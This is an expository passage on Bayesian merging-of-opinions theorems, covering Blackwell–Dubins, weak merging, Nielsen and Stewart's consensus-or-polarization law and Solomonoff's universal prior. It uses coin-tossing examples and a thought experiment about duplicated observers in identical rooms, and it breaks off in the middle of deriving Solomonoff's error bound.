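# Merging-of-opinions theorems and hypotheses about how many copies of an observer exist

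## Bayesian learning, observation streams and duplicated observers

Merging-of-opinions theorems are results in probability theory about people who start with different beliefs and then see the same evidence. Each theorem gives its own conditions under which these people can expect their predictions to become close and stay close as evidence accumulates. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known one in 1962. Philosophers and statisticians have since used it to defend the Bayesian account of learning, in which each person starts with their own probabilities and revises them as data come in.

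Merging-of-opinions theorems concern what people will observe, but two hypotheses can agree about that and still disagree about the world. Suppose a person has exact duplicates, with the same memories and the same experiences from one moment to the next. That person sees just what they would have seen without duplicates. A claim about how many duplicates an observer has is a copy-count hypothesis. Such hypotheses arise in physics. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) point out in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* that cosmologists have taken seriously many theories on which every possible observation occurs at least once in the history of the universe. If such a theory is true, an observer may well have duplicates. Whether shared evidence could bring two people to agree about a copy count depends on how Bayesian learning works.

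### Bayes' rule in odds form

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesians hold that a person's credences should obey the laws of probability at any one time and should be revised by conditionalization. Under this rule, a person who learns E and nothing more changes their credence in a hypothesis H to their old credence in H given E, which is P(H and E) / P(E). This is equivalent to dropping every possibility that E rules out and scaling up the credences in the rest by a common factor so that they total 1. The credences before this step are the prior, and those after it are the posterior.

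Write that formula for two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, and divide one by the other. P(E) cancels, and Bayes' rule in odds form remains:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. For example, a coin is either fair or weighted, with a 3/4 chance of heads if weighted. Someone with credence 1/4 that it is weighted has prior odds of 1:3. If the coin lands heads, the likelihood ratio is 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5, so the posterior odds are 1.5:3, or 1:2, and the credence that the coin is weighted rises to 1/3.

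Evidence changes a person's odds between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses give it different probabilities, because equal probabilities make the likelihood ratio 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats the same point as central to conditionalization: someone twice as confident in one possibility as in another should stay twice as confident after learning something true in both.

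### The problem of the priors

The rule doesn't determine the prior odds, and this matters more than the coin case suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a researcher who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. Whether the researcher should become more confident that the next one will be black depends on the prior. Priors that obey every law of probability can lead the researcher to expect either another black raven or a change of color. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, and their critics reply that this permits almost any conclusion.

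Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures*, ask how a scientific community can reach objective conclusions if its inferences depend on the priors its members happened to choose. Stewart and Sterkenburg, in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability*, describe two main answers, following the philosopher John Earman. A Bayesian can restrict the priors that people may hold, for instance by requiring equal credence in each face of a die about which they know nothing else, or can let people start with different priors and argue that the differences disappear as evidence accumulates.

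The second answer has been more popular. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage gave it in 1963, in a passage that Stewart and Sterkenburg quote, using the example of two neighbors with radically different opinions about a coin. After a long run of flips, Bayes' theorem will ordinarily have made their opinions "nearly indistinguishable". Edwards, Lindman and Savage thought this was one reason why people call empirical research objective. The idea is older than modern Bayesian statistics. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American pragmatist, wrote in 1878 that investigators may begin with the most antagonistic views, but inquiry carries them to the same conclusion. For Huttegger and colleagues, agreement between people is arguably the best available proxy for objectivity, and merging theorems specify when it will occur.

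This reply faces two objections. First, the theorems show only that each person is certain they will agree in the long run, not that they will, and the long run may be too long to be useful. Second, Stewart and Sterkenburg argue that opinions merge only if the priors are already related in a certain way (roughly, they must agree about which events have probability zero). A Bayesian must then either make this relation a requirement of rationality, which means restricting priors again, or admit that some rational people will never agree. The second objection seems right, but the reply still works in the many cases where the relation holds, such as a coin with an unknown bias.

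### Two people and a coin

Ada and Ben watch the same coin tosses, and neither knows the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads. Ada's prior on the bias is Beta(1,8) and Ben's is Beta(8,1), both taken from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The two parameters of a Beta distribution act like counts of imaginary past heads and tails. Each new head adds one to the first parameter, and each new tail adds one to the second. The forecast probability of heads on the next toss is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so Ada starts at 1/9 (about 0.11) and Ben at 8/9 (about 0.89).

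After n tosses with k heads, Ada's forecast is (1 + k)/(9 + n) and Ben's is (8 + k)/(9 + n). The gap between them is 7/(9 + n) for any k, so it starts at about 0.78 and approaches zero as n grows.

An observation stream is the sequence of data that an observer receives, which here is the sequence of tosses. Probability theorists describe what can be learned from a stream with collections of events. Fₙ is the collection of all events whose truth or falsity the first n tosses determine. For example, F₂ contains "the second toss lands heads" and "the first two tosses match". Each collection contains the one before it, because seeing another toss loses no information. F∞ contains all the events in these collections and everything that can be built from them with "not" and "or", where "or" may join a countable infinity of events.

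That last provision brings in events that no finite number of tosses could decide. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, mention the event that the share of heads tends to 1/4. An observer who saw the whole infinite stream would know whether this happened. F∞ thus represents everything an observer could learn from the stream given unlimited time.

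Comparing two people's opinions about all of F∞ requires a single measure of how far apart they are. The usual choice is total variation distance. Go through the events one at a time, note the difference between the probabilities that the two people give each, and take the largest (strictly, the least upper bound, in case no one event attains it):

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A

The distance is 0 when the two people agree about everything, and 1 when one of them is certain of something the other gives probability zero. Before the first toss, Ada and Ben disagree most about whether heads will make up less than half of all tosses in the long run. Ada gives this probability 255/256 and Ben gives it 1/256, so the distance is about 0.99.

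QuantEcon simulated Ada and Ben watching a coin with a bias of 0.65. Heads came up in 64.3 percent of the first 600 tosses. By then Ada's forecast for the next toss was about 0.635 and Ben's about 0.647, close enough for most purposes. Their total variation distance over the whole future was still 0.23. This distance covers every event in the rest of the stream, and they still differed noticeably on fine-grained ones, such as whether the long-run share of heads lies below a point near 0.64. By QuantEcon's approximation, the distance for this coin shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n. The worry about the long run therefore has a basis even in this easy case, since reducing the distance to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

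### Claims about the stream and claims about what lies behind it

The claim that a coin's next toss will land heads is about a future observation, while the claim that its bias is 0.65 is about the world that produces the observations. Nobody can observe the bias directly, but by the law of large numbers the share of heads tends to the bias with probability 1, so someone who saw the whole infinite stream of tosses could infer it. The claim that the coin was struck in Denver is also about the world behind the tosses, but the stream may provide no evidence for or against it. If coins from Denver and Philadelphia behave alike, each possible sequence of tosses has the same probability under both hypotheses.

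Such hypotheses are easy to overlook because the standard mathematical setting leaves them out. In QuantEcon's model, a possible world is an infinite sequence of tosses, so F∞ contains every event. Stewart and Nielsen assume the same, with the gloss that information "eventually captures all propositions of interest". This assumption is harmless if only the tosses are of interest. Studying where the coin was minted requires a larger model, in which a possible world specifies both a sequence of tosses and a place of manufacture, and F∞ no longer contains every event.

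### Self-locating propositions and duplicates

Duplicated observers introduce self-locating propositions, which are about who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) illustrates the difference with a person who knows everything a map shows but not where to put the "you are here" arrow. The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods, one who lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and one who lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every fact about what their world is like but doesn't know which god he is.

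Self-locating propositions can also serve as evidence. Dorr and Arntzenius describe a group of 21 friends who book all 21 rooms of a hotel. One of them half remembers from the brochure that either all but one of the rooms are red or only one is, and the two possibilities seem equally likely. The friends pick rooms at random, and this guest gets a red one. "Someone is in a red room" was bound to be true either way, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. "I am in a red room" has probability 20/21 if the hotel is mostly red and 1/21 if it is not, so it raises the odds that the hotel is mostly red from 1:1 to 20:1.

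Unlike the guests in that hotel, duplicates see the same things. In Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, a villain on the moon learns that his enemies have put a duplicate of him in a replica of his battlestation, and that the duplicate's experiences match his own at each moment. Elga argues that the villain should then give equal credence to being the duplicate and being the original. The argument applies only to people within a single possible world. Elga rejects as absurd spreading credence evenly over indistinguishable predicaments in different possible worlds, so the argument does not determine how likely it is that duplicates exist.

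Elga's villain and his duplicate would start to have different experiences if the duplicate refused to surrender, because the villain's enemies would then torture the duplicate. Perfect duplicates, by contrast, have the same experiences at every moment, past and future.

### One room or ten

Suppose Ada and Ben now watch the tosses on a screen in a sealed room. Either theirs is the only room in the world (N = 1), or there are ten identical rooms (N = 10). In the second case, each room holds a perfect copy of Ada and a perfect copy of Ben, and all ten screens show the same tosses.

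Both regard N as independent of the bias. If a reliable voice told Ada the number of rooms before the first toss, her forecast for heads would still be 1/9. Elga relies on a similar independence. In his case, experimenters toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and duplicate a man called Al however it lands, so Al should still assign heads a probability of 10 percent when he wakes up.

Before any adjustment for how many observers each of the two worlds contains, Ada gives N = 10 a credence of 0.5 and Ben gives it 0.1. Philosophers disagree about this adjustment.

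| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on the coin's bias | Beta(1,8) | Beta(8,1) |
| Forecast of heads on the first toss | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Credence that N = 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Odds of N = 10 to N = 1 | 1:1 | 1:9 |

The number of rooms is a fact about the world, but which room an Ada occupies is a self-locating matter. An Ada who became certain that N = 10 would still not know which of the ten rooms she was in, just as Lewis's gods know everything about what their world is like but not which god each of them is.

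Ada and Ben thus disagree about the coin and about the number of rooms, although both have reasoned correctly from the same information. They will both see every toss. Which of their disagreements can the tosses remove?

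## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

The tosses can remove Ada and Ben's disagreement about the coin. Simple arithmetic shows that their forecasts for the next toss converge, but it depends on their Beta priors. Blackwell and Dubins proved a much more general result, which applies to any stream of observations and covers every event in the rest of the stream as well as the next observation.

### Statement of the theorem

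Two people have priors P and Q over the possible observation streams. After n observations, each has a forecast of the whole future, which assigns a probability to every event that the remaining observations could settle. Let dₙ be the total variation distance between the two forecasts.

Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if every event with P-probability zero also has Q-probability zero. The two people may disagree wildly about how likely things are, as long as the person with prior Q gives no positive probability to anything that has probability zero for the other. The theorem is then:

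If Q ≪ P, then dₙ → 0 with Q-probability one.

The theorem has two technical conditions. Both priors must be countably additive, meaning that the probability of a countable infinity of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate probabilities. According to the restatement of the theorem in Miller and Sanchirico (1996), *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, P must also be "predictive", meaning that there is a well-defined forecast of the future for each possible past. Coin tosses and streams of real-valued measurements meet this second condition automatically.

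The conclusion holds with Q-probability one, so the person with prior Q is certain that the two people's opinions will merge, but the person with prior P need not be. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, likewise reads the theorem as a result about what one forecaster believes will happen to both. For both to be certain of merging, the priors must be mutually absolutely continuous (Q ≪ P and P ≪ Q).

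An exercise from QuantEcon shows how much the one-sided and mutual conditions can differ. Cora's prior for a coin's probability of heads is uniform from 0 to 1/2, and Dan's is uniform from 0 to 1. Cora's probability for any event is at most twice Dan's, so her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his. The reverse fails, because Dan gives probability 1/2 to a long-run share of heads above 1/2 and Cora gives it zero. Cora's opinion is always what Dan's would be if he learned that the coin's probability of heads was below 1/2, and the distance between their opinions equals Dan's current probability that it is above 1/2. This distance starts at 1/2, then falls to 0 if the coin favors tails or rises to 1 if it favors heads. Cora is therefore certain that their opinions will merge, and Dan gives this a probability of 1/2.

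By contrast, Ada and Ben both have priors with positive density at every bias between 0 and 1. Neither of them rules out anything about the tosses that the other allows, so each is certain that their opinions will merge.

### The proof

Blackwell and Dubins's result follows from watching a single number, the likelihood ratio between the two priors, as the data come in. The steps below are QuantEcon's. Let Q be Ada's prior and P be Ben's, and define

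Zₙ = Q(first n observations) / P(first n observations)

If the first toss lands heads, Z₁ = (1/9)/(8/9) = 1/8. If it lands tails, Z₁ = 8. Before any toss, Z₀ = 1.

**Step 1: Zₙ is a martingale under P.** A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Ben's expected value for Z₁ is (8/9 × 1/8) + (1/9 × 8) = 1, which is Z₀. The same holds at every step, because multiplying each ratio Q/P by P gives Q, and the Q-probabilities of the data so far followed by each possible next observation add up to the Q-probability of the data so far.

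**Step 2: there is a likelihood ratio for complete worlds.** A particular infinite sequence usually has probability zero under both priors, so dividing one probability by the other doesn't give a likelihood ratio. But if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P (Q ≪ P), the Radon–Nikodym theorem provides one. It is a function Z on the possible worlds, written dQ/dP, such that for every event A, Q(A) is the expected value under P of the function that equals Z on A and zero elsewhere. Zₙ is Ben's estimate of Z after n observations, meaning the expected value of Z under P given those observations.

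**Step 3: Zₙ converges to Z.** By Lévy's upward theorem, a person's estimates of a fixed quantity converge, as information accumulates, to the estimate the person would make after seeing the entire stream. Thus Zₙ → E_P[Z | F∞] with P-probability one. If F∞ contains every event in the space, someone who has seen the whole stream knows Z exactly, so the limit is Z.

This step of the proof requires the observations to generate the whole event space, as they do when a possible world is just a sequence of tosses. If a possible world also includes facts that no toss could reveal, such as where the coin was minted or how many rooms exist, Zₙ still converges, but its limit may be only an average of Z over those facts, and the remaining steps would then fail.

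**Step 4: the distance depends on how uncertain Z still is.** Once the data are in, Ada's forecast has density Z/Zₙ relative to Ben's. She gives a future more weight than he does wherever Z is greater than Zₙ, so the event on which they differ most is the event that Z > Zₙ. The density averages 1 under Ben's forecast, so its total excess above 1 equals its total shortfall below 1, and each is half of the average absolute difference. This gives

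dₙ = E_P[|Z − Zₙ| given the data] / 2Zₙ

Disagreement about the future is therefore half of Ben's expected error in estimating Z, as a proportion of the estimate.

**Step 5: the denominator stays away from zero.** Zₙ tends to Z, which is positive with Q-probability one. This is because the Q-probability that Z = 0 is the P-average of Z over worlds where Z = 0, and that average is zero.

**Step 6: the numerator tends to zero.** Step 3 isn't quite enough to show this, because Ben's estimate might be close to the true Z while he still gives a tiny probability to enormous values of Z, which could keep his expected error large. To handle those values, we pick a number M and split Z into U, the smaller of Z and M, and V, the amount by which Z exceeds M (zero if it doesn't). If Uₙ and Vₙ are Ben's estimates of U and V, his expected error about Z is at most his expected error about U plus 2Vₙ.

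The error about U can never exceed M, and this makes it manageable. Let Wₘ be the largest error about U that Ben ever makes from toss m onward. At any later toss his expected error about U is at most his estimate of Wₘ. That estimate tends to Wₘ, and Wₘ shrinks to zero as m grows. Meanwhile Vₙ tends to V. In the limit, then, the numerator is at most 2V. But M was arbitrary and Z is finite, so M can be larger than Z, which makes V zero. The numerator tends to zero with P-probability one, and absolute continuity carries this over to Q. ∎

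The distance does not have to fall at each step. QuantEcon constructs two priors over five possible worlds that start 0.2 apart. The first observation raises the expected distance to 0.233 under one prior and 0.3 under the other, and the second identifies the world and ends the disagreement. Opinions about a single event can also separate sharply. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart adapt an example in which two people give a claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and both regard a fair coin as independent of G. They agree that there is a 1/2 chance of a match, where either G is true and the coin lands heads or G is false and it lands tails. If they learn that the coin landed heads, a match requires G to be true, so their probabilities for a match become 0.1 and 0.9.

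### How fast Ada and Ben merge

For Ada and Ben, the limit Z is the ratio of Ada's prior density to Ben's at the long-run share of heads, which is ((1 − p)/p)⁷ when that share is p. For a coin with a bias of 0.65, this is about 1/76. In QuantEcon's simulation of such a coin, the first 600 tosses were about 59 times as probable on Ben's prior as on Ada's, and this figure was still approaching 76. Ada and Ben therefore never come to agree about how probable the past tosses were. Their forecasts still merge, because the distance formula contains only the remaining uncertainty about Z, and both are becoming sure of its value.

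The distance over the whole future, still 0.23 after 600 tosses of that simulation, falls much more slowly than the gap of 7/(n + 9) between their forecasts of the next toss. QuantEcon also calculated the average distance over all the streams that a coin with a bias of 0.65 could produce:

| Tosses seen | Gap between forecasts of the next toss | Average distance over the whole future |
|---|---|---|
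| 0 | 0.778 | 0.992 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.519 |
| 500 | 0.014 | 0.255 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.183 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.058 |

The two columns differ because the infinite future would reveal the bias. The distance between Ada's and Ben's forecasts of the whole future therefore equals the distance between their posteriors for the bias. After 600 tosses, each posterior is roughly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the centers are 0.0115 apart. The curves are so narrow that even this small gap leaves a noticeable part of each outside the other. As the number of tosses n grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the width of the curves shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The distance between the posteriors depends on the ratio of the gap to the width, so it shrinks like 1/√n.

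Merging takes far longer for some coins. QuantEcon drew 80 biases at random from Ada's prior and simulated a stream of tosses for each. The average distance was 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. The five slowest streams all came from coins with a bias below 0.004, which almost never landed heads. Ben's prior density at a bias of p is 8p⁷, which is tiny for such coins, so he needs to see a great many tails before he gives them much weight. The theorem gives no rate of merging, so it doesn't show how slow merging can be. Vovk thinks this limitation is important enough to call for a different kind of result.

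### Coins with a fixed bias

The theorem does not guarantee that Ada's and Ben's opinions will merge when they watch the simulated coin. QuantEcon fixed the coin's bias at 0.65, so with probability one the share of heads tends to 0.65. Ada and Ben both give that event probability zero, because each spreads credence smoothly over a continuum of biases and gives no single value positive probability. The theorem allows exceptions with Q-probability zero, and every stream of this kind could be among them. The philosopher John Earman, whom Nielsen and Stewart quote, complained that the phrase "almost surely" can serve as "a rug under which some unpleasant facts are swept".

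The Bernstein–von Mises theorem shows that the unpleasant fact is harmless here. If the tosses come from a coin with a fixed bias p strictly between 0 and 1, each person's posterior after n tosses approaches the normal distribution centered on the observed share of heads with variance p(1 − p)/n. Ada's and Ben's posteriors both approach this distribution, so they approach each other. This result relies on the smooth, one-parameter structure of the coin problem, which Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not require.

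Ada's and Ben's forecasts can merge with each other without merging with the true probabilities. If Q is the process that generates the data and P is an observer's prior, the theorem implies that the observer's forecasts of the whole future merge with the true probabilities when Q ≪ P. Ada's prior does not meet this condition for a coin of bias 0.65. Under the true process, the share of heads tends to 0.65 with probability one, but Ada gives this event probability zero after any number of tosses. The distance between her forecast of the whole future and the true one is therefore always 1, even though her forecast of the next toss tends to 0.65 and her forecasts merge with Ben's.

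Ada would pass if she had put any positive credence on a bias of exactly 0.65. Game theorists would then say that her prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it is a weighted average of processes with positive weight on the true one. Ray Solomonoff's universal mixture of computable hypotheses has a grain of truth for every computable process, which makes it a dominating prior. Miller and Sanchirico criticize the assumption in general. There are uncountably many possible processes, and a prior can put positive weight on only countably many of them, so an observer who has a grain of truth knows a great deal before the first observation.

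### Priors that contradict each other

Suppose Eva is certain that a coin's bias is exactly 0.30 and Finn is certain that it is exactly 0.75. Their priors are mutually singular, meaning that some event has probability one under one prior and probability zero under the other. Here, that event is that the share of heads tends to 0.75. Conditionalization can't change either of these probabilities, so the distance between their forecasts of the whole future stays at 1 however many tosses they see. Both update correctly on the same data, but their forecasts of the next toss never change and so stay 0.45 apart.

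Miller and Sanchirico use bets to explain why persistent disagreement always has this source. Eva and Finn could agree that Eva pays Finn $2.11 whenever the coin lands heads and Finn pays Eva $2.33 whenever it lands tails. Each expects to gain an average of $1 per toss. By the law of large numbers, Finn is certain that his average winnings will tend to $1 and Eva is certain that hers will, so they disagree about which outcomes are possible.

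The same construction yields a second proof of the theorem, by contradiction. Suppose that two people's forecasts fail to merge. Then there is some ε such that, with positive Q-probability, they disagree by more than ε about some future event infinitely often. Each time, they can make a bet from which both expect to gain $1, with stakes of at most $2/ε, and wait for it to settle before making the next. Since the bets don't overlap and the stakes are bounded, a law of large numbers applies. Where the disagreements never end, some long-run result has probability one under Q and zero under P. Q is therefore not absolutely continuous with respect to P, which contradicts the theorem's assumption. This proof is longer than the one with Zₙ, but it makes the assumption easier to assess. Assuming absolute continuity is close to assuming that nobody will ever be able to set up an endless series of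 bets that both sides are sure of winning.

This assumption is reasonable when there are finitely many possible outcomes, because anyone who gives each of them some probability satisfies it. Miller and Sanchirico point out that this intuition is misleading when there are infinitely many. Someone who gives every sequence of n coin tosses the same probability, for every n, has the same prior as someone certain that the coin is fair. That person gives probability zero to any long-run share of heads other than one half, despite seeming open-minded.

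Nielsen and Stewart add that no prior over a large space has all others absolutely continuous with respect to it, so there is no obvious standard that rational people could be required to meet. Earman had suggested that sharing judgments of zero probability might be part of what makes a group a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this makes it true by definition that scientists satisfy the condition, which doesn't help us find out whether actual researchers do. Their criticism seems right as a claim about rationality, but it has less force where people already agree on the form of the problem. Blackwell and Dubins's own example was a sequence of independent observations with a common distribution that depends on finitely many unknown parameters. For such problems, mutual absolute continuity requires little more than that nobody rule out a range of parameter values that others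 allow.

The absolute continuity condition cannot simply be dropped. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse. If every finite stretch of data that has positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, then a person with prior Q can be certain of merging only if Q ≪ P. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) also describes absolute continuity as essentially necessary.

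### Weak merging

The converse holds for merging in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, called strong merging, in which forecasts converge over the entire future at once. Few people have or need opinions about infinitely many coin tosses, so Kalai and Lehrer (1992), in *Weak and strong merging of opinions*, studied a less demanding kind of agreement. Forecasts merge weakly if they converge for any fixed number of future observations, such as the next one or the next hundred.

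Ada's forecasts merge weakly, but not strongly, with the true probabilities of the coin whose bias is 0.65. Another example, from QuantEcon, shows what makes the difference. Two people watch a series of measurements that both expect to be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The first person expects a mean of 0 throughout, and the second expects a mean of 2/m for reading number m. After 100 readings, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is 0.08, and it keeps falling to zero. If the second person instead expects the mean to decline more slowly, as 2/√m, the distance between their forecasts of the next reading alone is again about 0.08 after 100 readings and falling, but the distance over the whole future stays at 1.

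The two people's opinions merge if the differences still to come, measured by the squares of the expected means, have a finite sum. In the first case the squares are 4/m², and their sum is finite. In the second case they are 4/m, and their sum is infinite, so the stream contains enough information in the long run to tell the two hypotheses apart with certainty, and the two people are certain of opposite results. Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 that when both people treat the observations as independent and agree on what is possible at each one, their priors are either mutually absolutely continuous or mutually singular.

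Weak merging is enough for many purposes. Noguchi (2015) notes that it suffices for players in a repeated game to learn to play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy, and that later work on learning in games has mostly focused on it. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, weakened the requirement further, asking only that forecasts of the near future become close at almost all times. They found many cases in which this happens without absolute continuity. Eva and Finn's forecasts do not meet even this weaker requirement.

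### Consensus or polarization

Absolute continuity can also hold in part. Nielsen and Stewart start from the Lebesgue decomposition theorem, by which any prior Q is a weighted average of two others:

Q = δQₐ + (1 − δ)Qₛ

Qₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and Qₛ and P are mutually singular. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures the degree to which Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Their result, which they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law, gives Q exactly two possibilities:

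Q(dₙ → 0) = δ and Q(dₙ → 1) = 1 − δ

The idea of the proof is to treat a draw from Q as starting with a coin toss that lands heads with probability δ. If the coin lands heads, the data come from Qₐ, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem ensures merging. If it lands tails, the data come from Qₛ. Some event then has probability 1 under Qₛ and probability 0 under P, and no amount of evidence changes either probability. When δ = 1, the law reduces to the original theorem.

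For Dan, δ = 1/2, because his uniform prior is half Cora's prior and half a uniform prior on biases above 1/2, which she excludes. He should therefore assign probability 1/2 to agreement and 1/2 to complete polarization, as the direct calculation showed. He can't coherently give positive probability to their ending up 0.6 apart, or to their alternately drawing closer and separating forever.

The law also covers a case that Vovk complained about, in which two forecasters agree about everything except two events. The first forecaster gives one event a probability of one in a million and the other zero, and the second forecaster does the reverse. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply, although the forecasters are nearly identical. By Nielsen and Stewart's law, δ is 0.999999, and each forecaster assigns that probability to merging with the other.

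Nielsen and Stewart need the evidence to be shared and complete. It is shared if Q gives positive probability to a finite stretch of data only when P does too. It is complete if the observations eventually settle every event in the space. Completeness is the assumption in step 3 of the proof that F∞ contains every event.

### Disagreement about what the observations leave open

Without completeness, people can disagree forever even if their priors are mutually absolutely continuous. Suppose two people have the same prior on a coin's bias but disagree about which mint made it. One has credence 0.9 in Denver and 0.1 in Philadelphia, the other has the reverse, and both think the bias doesn't depend on the mint. Neither rules out anything the other allows, so their priors are mutually absolutely continuous even on the larger space that includes the mint. But their opinions never merge on that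 space, because the tosses give no evidence about the mint.

The proof fails in this example because Zₙ does not converge to Z. Let Q be the prior of the person who favors Denver. The full likelihood ratio Z is 0.9/0.1 = 9 if the coin came from Denver and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 if it came from Philadelphia. But both people give any run of tosses the same probability, so Zₙ is 1 at every stage. Its limit, by step 3, is the P-average of Z given the whole stream, which is (0.1 × 9) + (0.9 × 1/9) = 1. The expected error in the numerator is (0.1 × 8) + (0.9 × 8/9) = 1.6, and half of that is 0.8, so the two people are 0.8 apart before the first toss and after every toss. Under complete evidence, the consensus-or-polarization law would rule out a permanent distance of 0.8.

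Eva and Finn's dispute is different because the tosses are highly relevant to it. Vovk makes this precise without relying on anyone's prior. A sceptic with play money bets against two forecasters at the odds each offers. Vovk proves that the sceptic has a strategy which guarantees that either the forecasts of the whole future converge or the sceptic's winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. The proof requires neither absolute continuity nor any assumption about where the data come from.

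The sceptic starts with one unit to bet against Eva and one to bet against Finn, and can place the bets so that the product of the two holdings grows by the same factor whichever way the coin lands. The geometric mean of the holdings rises by about 12 percent per toss and reaches about 85,000 after 100 tosses, so at least one holding must be that large. Eva and Finn will not change their minds, but anyone keeping the accounts can see that at least one of them has forecast badly.

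The same sceptic makes no money from the dispute about the mint. Both people offer identical odds on every sequence of tosses, so no sequence counts against either of them. Someone could bet directly on whether the coin was minted in Denver, but the tosses would never settle that bet.

Pomatto and colleagues describe a similar mathematical case. Savage's axioms for rational preference permit probabilities that are not countably additive. Without countable additivity, two opinions can agree about every finite stretch of data and still differ about some event in the infinite stream. Pomatto and colleagues show that a prior that averages two such opinions merges with neither, although both are absolutely continuous with respect to it, because the available data support the two equally. Countable additivity prevents this within F∞, because the probabilities of finite stretches then determine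 the probabilities of all other events in F∞. Opinions that agree about all finite data can still differ about events outside F∞, such as the coin's having come from Denver.

Eva could start to learn from the tosses if she moved a little of her credence to other biases. The two people who disagree about the mint have nothing to correct in their priors, but they need a different source of evidence, such as the mint mark.

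## Solomonoff's convergence theorem

Eva could have avoided her permanent error by leaving some credence for other biases. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that leaves some credence for every process a computer can simulate. It meets the absolute continuity condition of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem for all of these processes. It also has a limit on its total prediction error, which the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not provide.

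### Two definitions of the prior

Take an idealized computer U that reads a tape of zeros and ones and prints a string of zeros and ones, which it cannot later erase. U is universal if it can imitate every other machine of this kind. For each such machine there is a fixed string of bits, an interpreter, that makes U treat the rest of its input as that machine would. Solomonoff's prior gives a string x the probability

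M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), over the programs p that make U print a string beginning with x

The sum includes only minimal programs, which would no longer print x if any bits were removed from the end. If a fair coin decides each bit of the input, the input starts with a given k-bit program with probability 2^(−k). M(x) is therefore the probability that random input makes U print x.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the preference for short programs comes from treating all inputs alike. Of the 2^L inputs of some large length L, 2^(L−k) begin with a given k-bit program, so that program's share is 2^(−k). A program n bits longer has a share 2^n times smaller.

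Random input also makes room for chance processes. A short program that copies the rest of its input to the output simulates a fair coin. A slightly longer one can use the incoming bits to decide whether a random number lies below 0.65, and so simulate the coin that Ada and Ben watched. This suggests a second definition of M, as a weighted average of processes:

M(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x), over the computable measures ν

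A measure here is a probability distribution over streams. It is computable if some program can calculate the probability of any finite string to any desired accuracy. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this for ν, and the weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)). *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) showed that the two definitions are equivalent. According to *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), every universal mixture equals the program sum for some universal machine, and every program sum is a universal mixture.

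Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 can add up to less than M(x). The weighted average must then include measures with the same shortfall. The usual fix is to rescale the forecast at each step so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Leike (2016) proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that rescaling never lowers the probability of any string, so the results below also hold for the rescaled prior. From here on, M is the rescaled version.

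### Domination and the error bound

Let μ be the computable measure that generates the stream. A sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), for every finite string x

This property is called domination. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, describes it as a strong form of absolute continuity. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the probability M assigns to the data is always at least 2^(−100) times their probability under the true process, however long the stream becomes.

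Domination is simplest to apply when μ produces one fixed sequence with certainty, so that μ(x) = 1 for every beginning x of that sequence. Someone who always guesses the bit to which M gives the higher probability is wrong only when M gives the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so each wrong guess at least halves M(x). Since M(x) starts at 1 and cannot fall below 2^(−100), Leike concludes that the guesser makes at most 100 mistakes in the whole infinite sequence.

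With a chance process nobody can avoid wrong guesses, so the error that matters is the gap eₜ between M's probability that bit t will be 0 and the true probability. To limit it, consider ln(μ(x)/M(x)) after n bits. Its expected value under μ is the relative entropy between μ and M, and by domination this is at most K(μ) ln 2. The probability of a string is a product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. The expected value of each term is the relative entropy between the two forecasts of that bit. By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy between two forecasts of a single bit is at least twice the square of the gap between them. Adding up the terms gives

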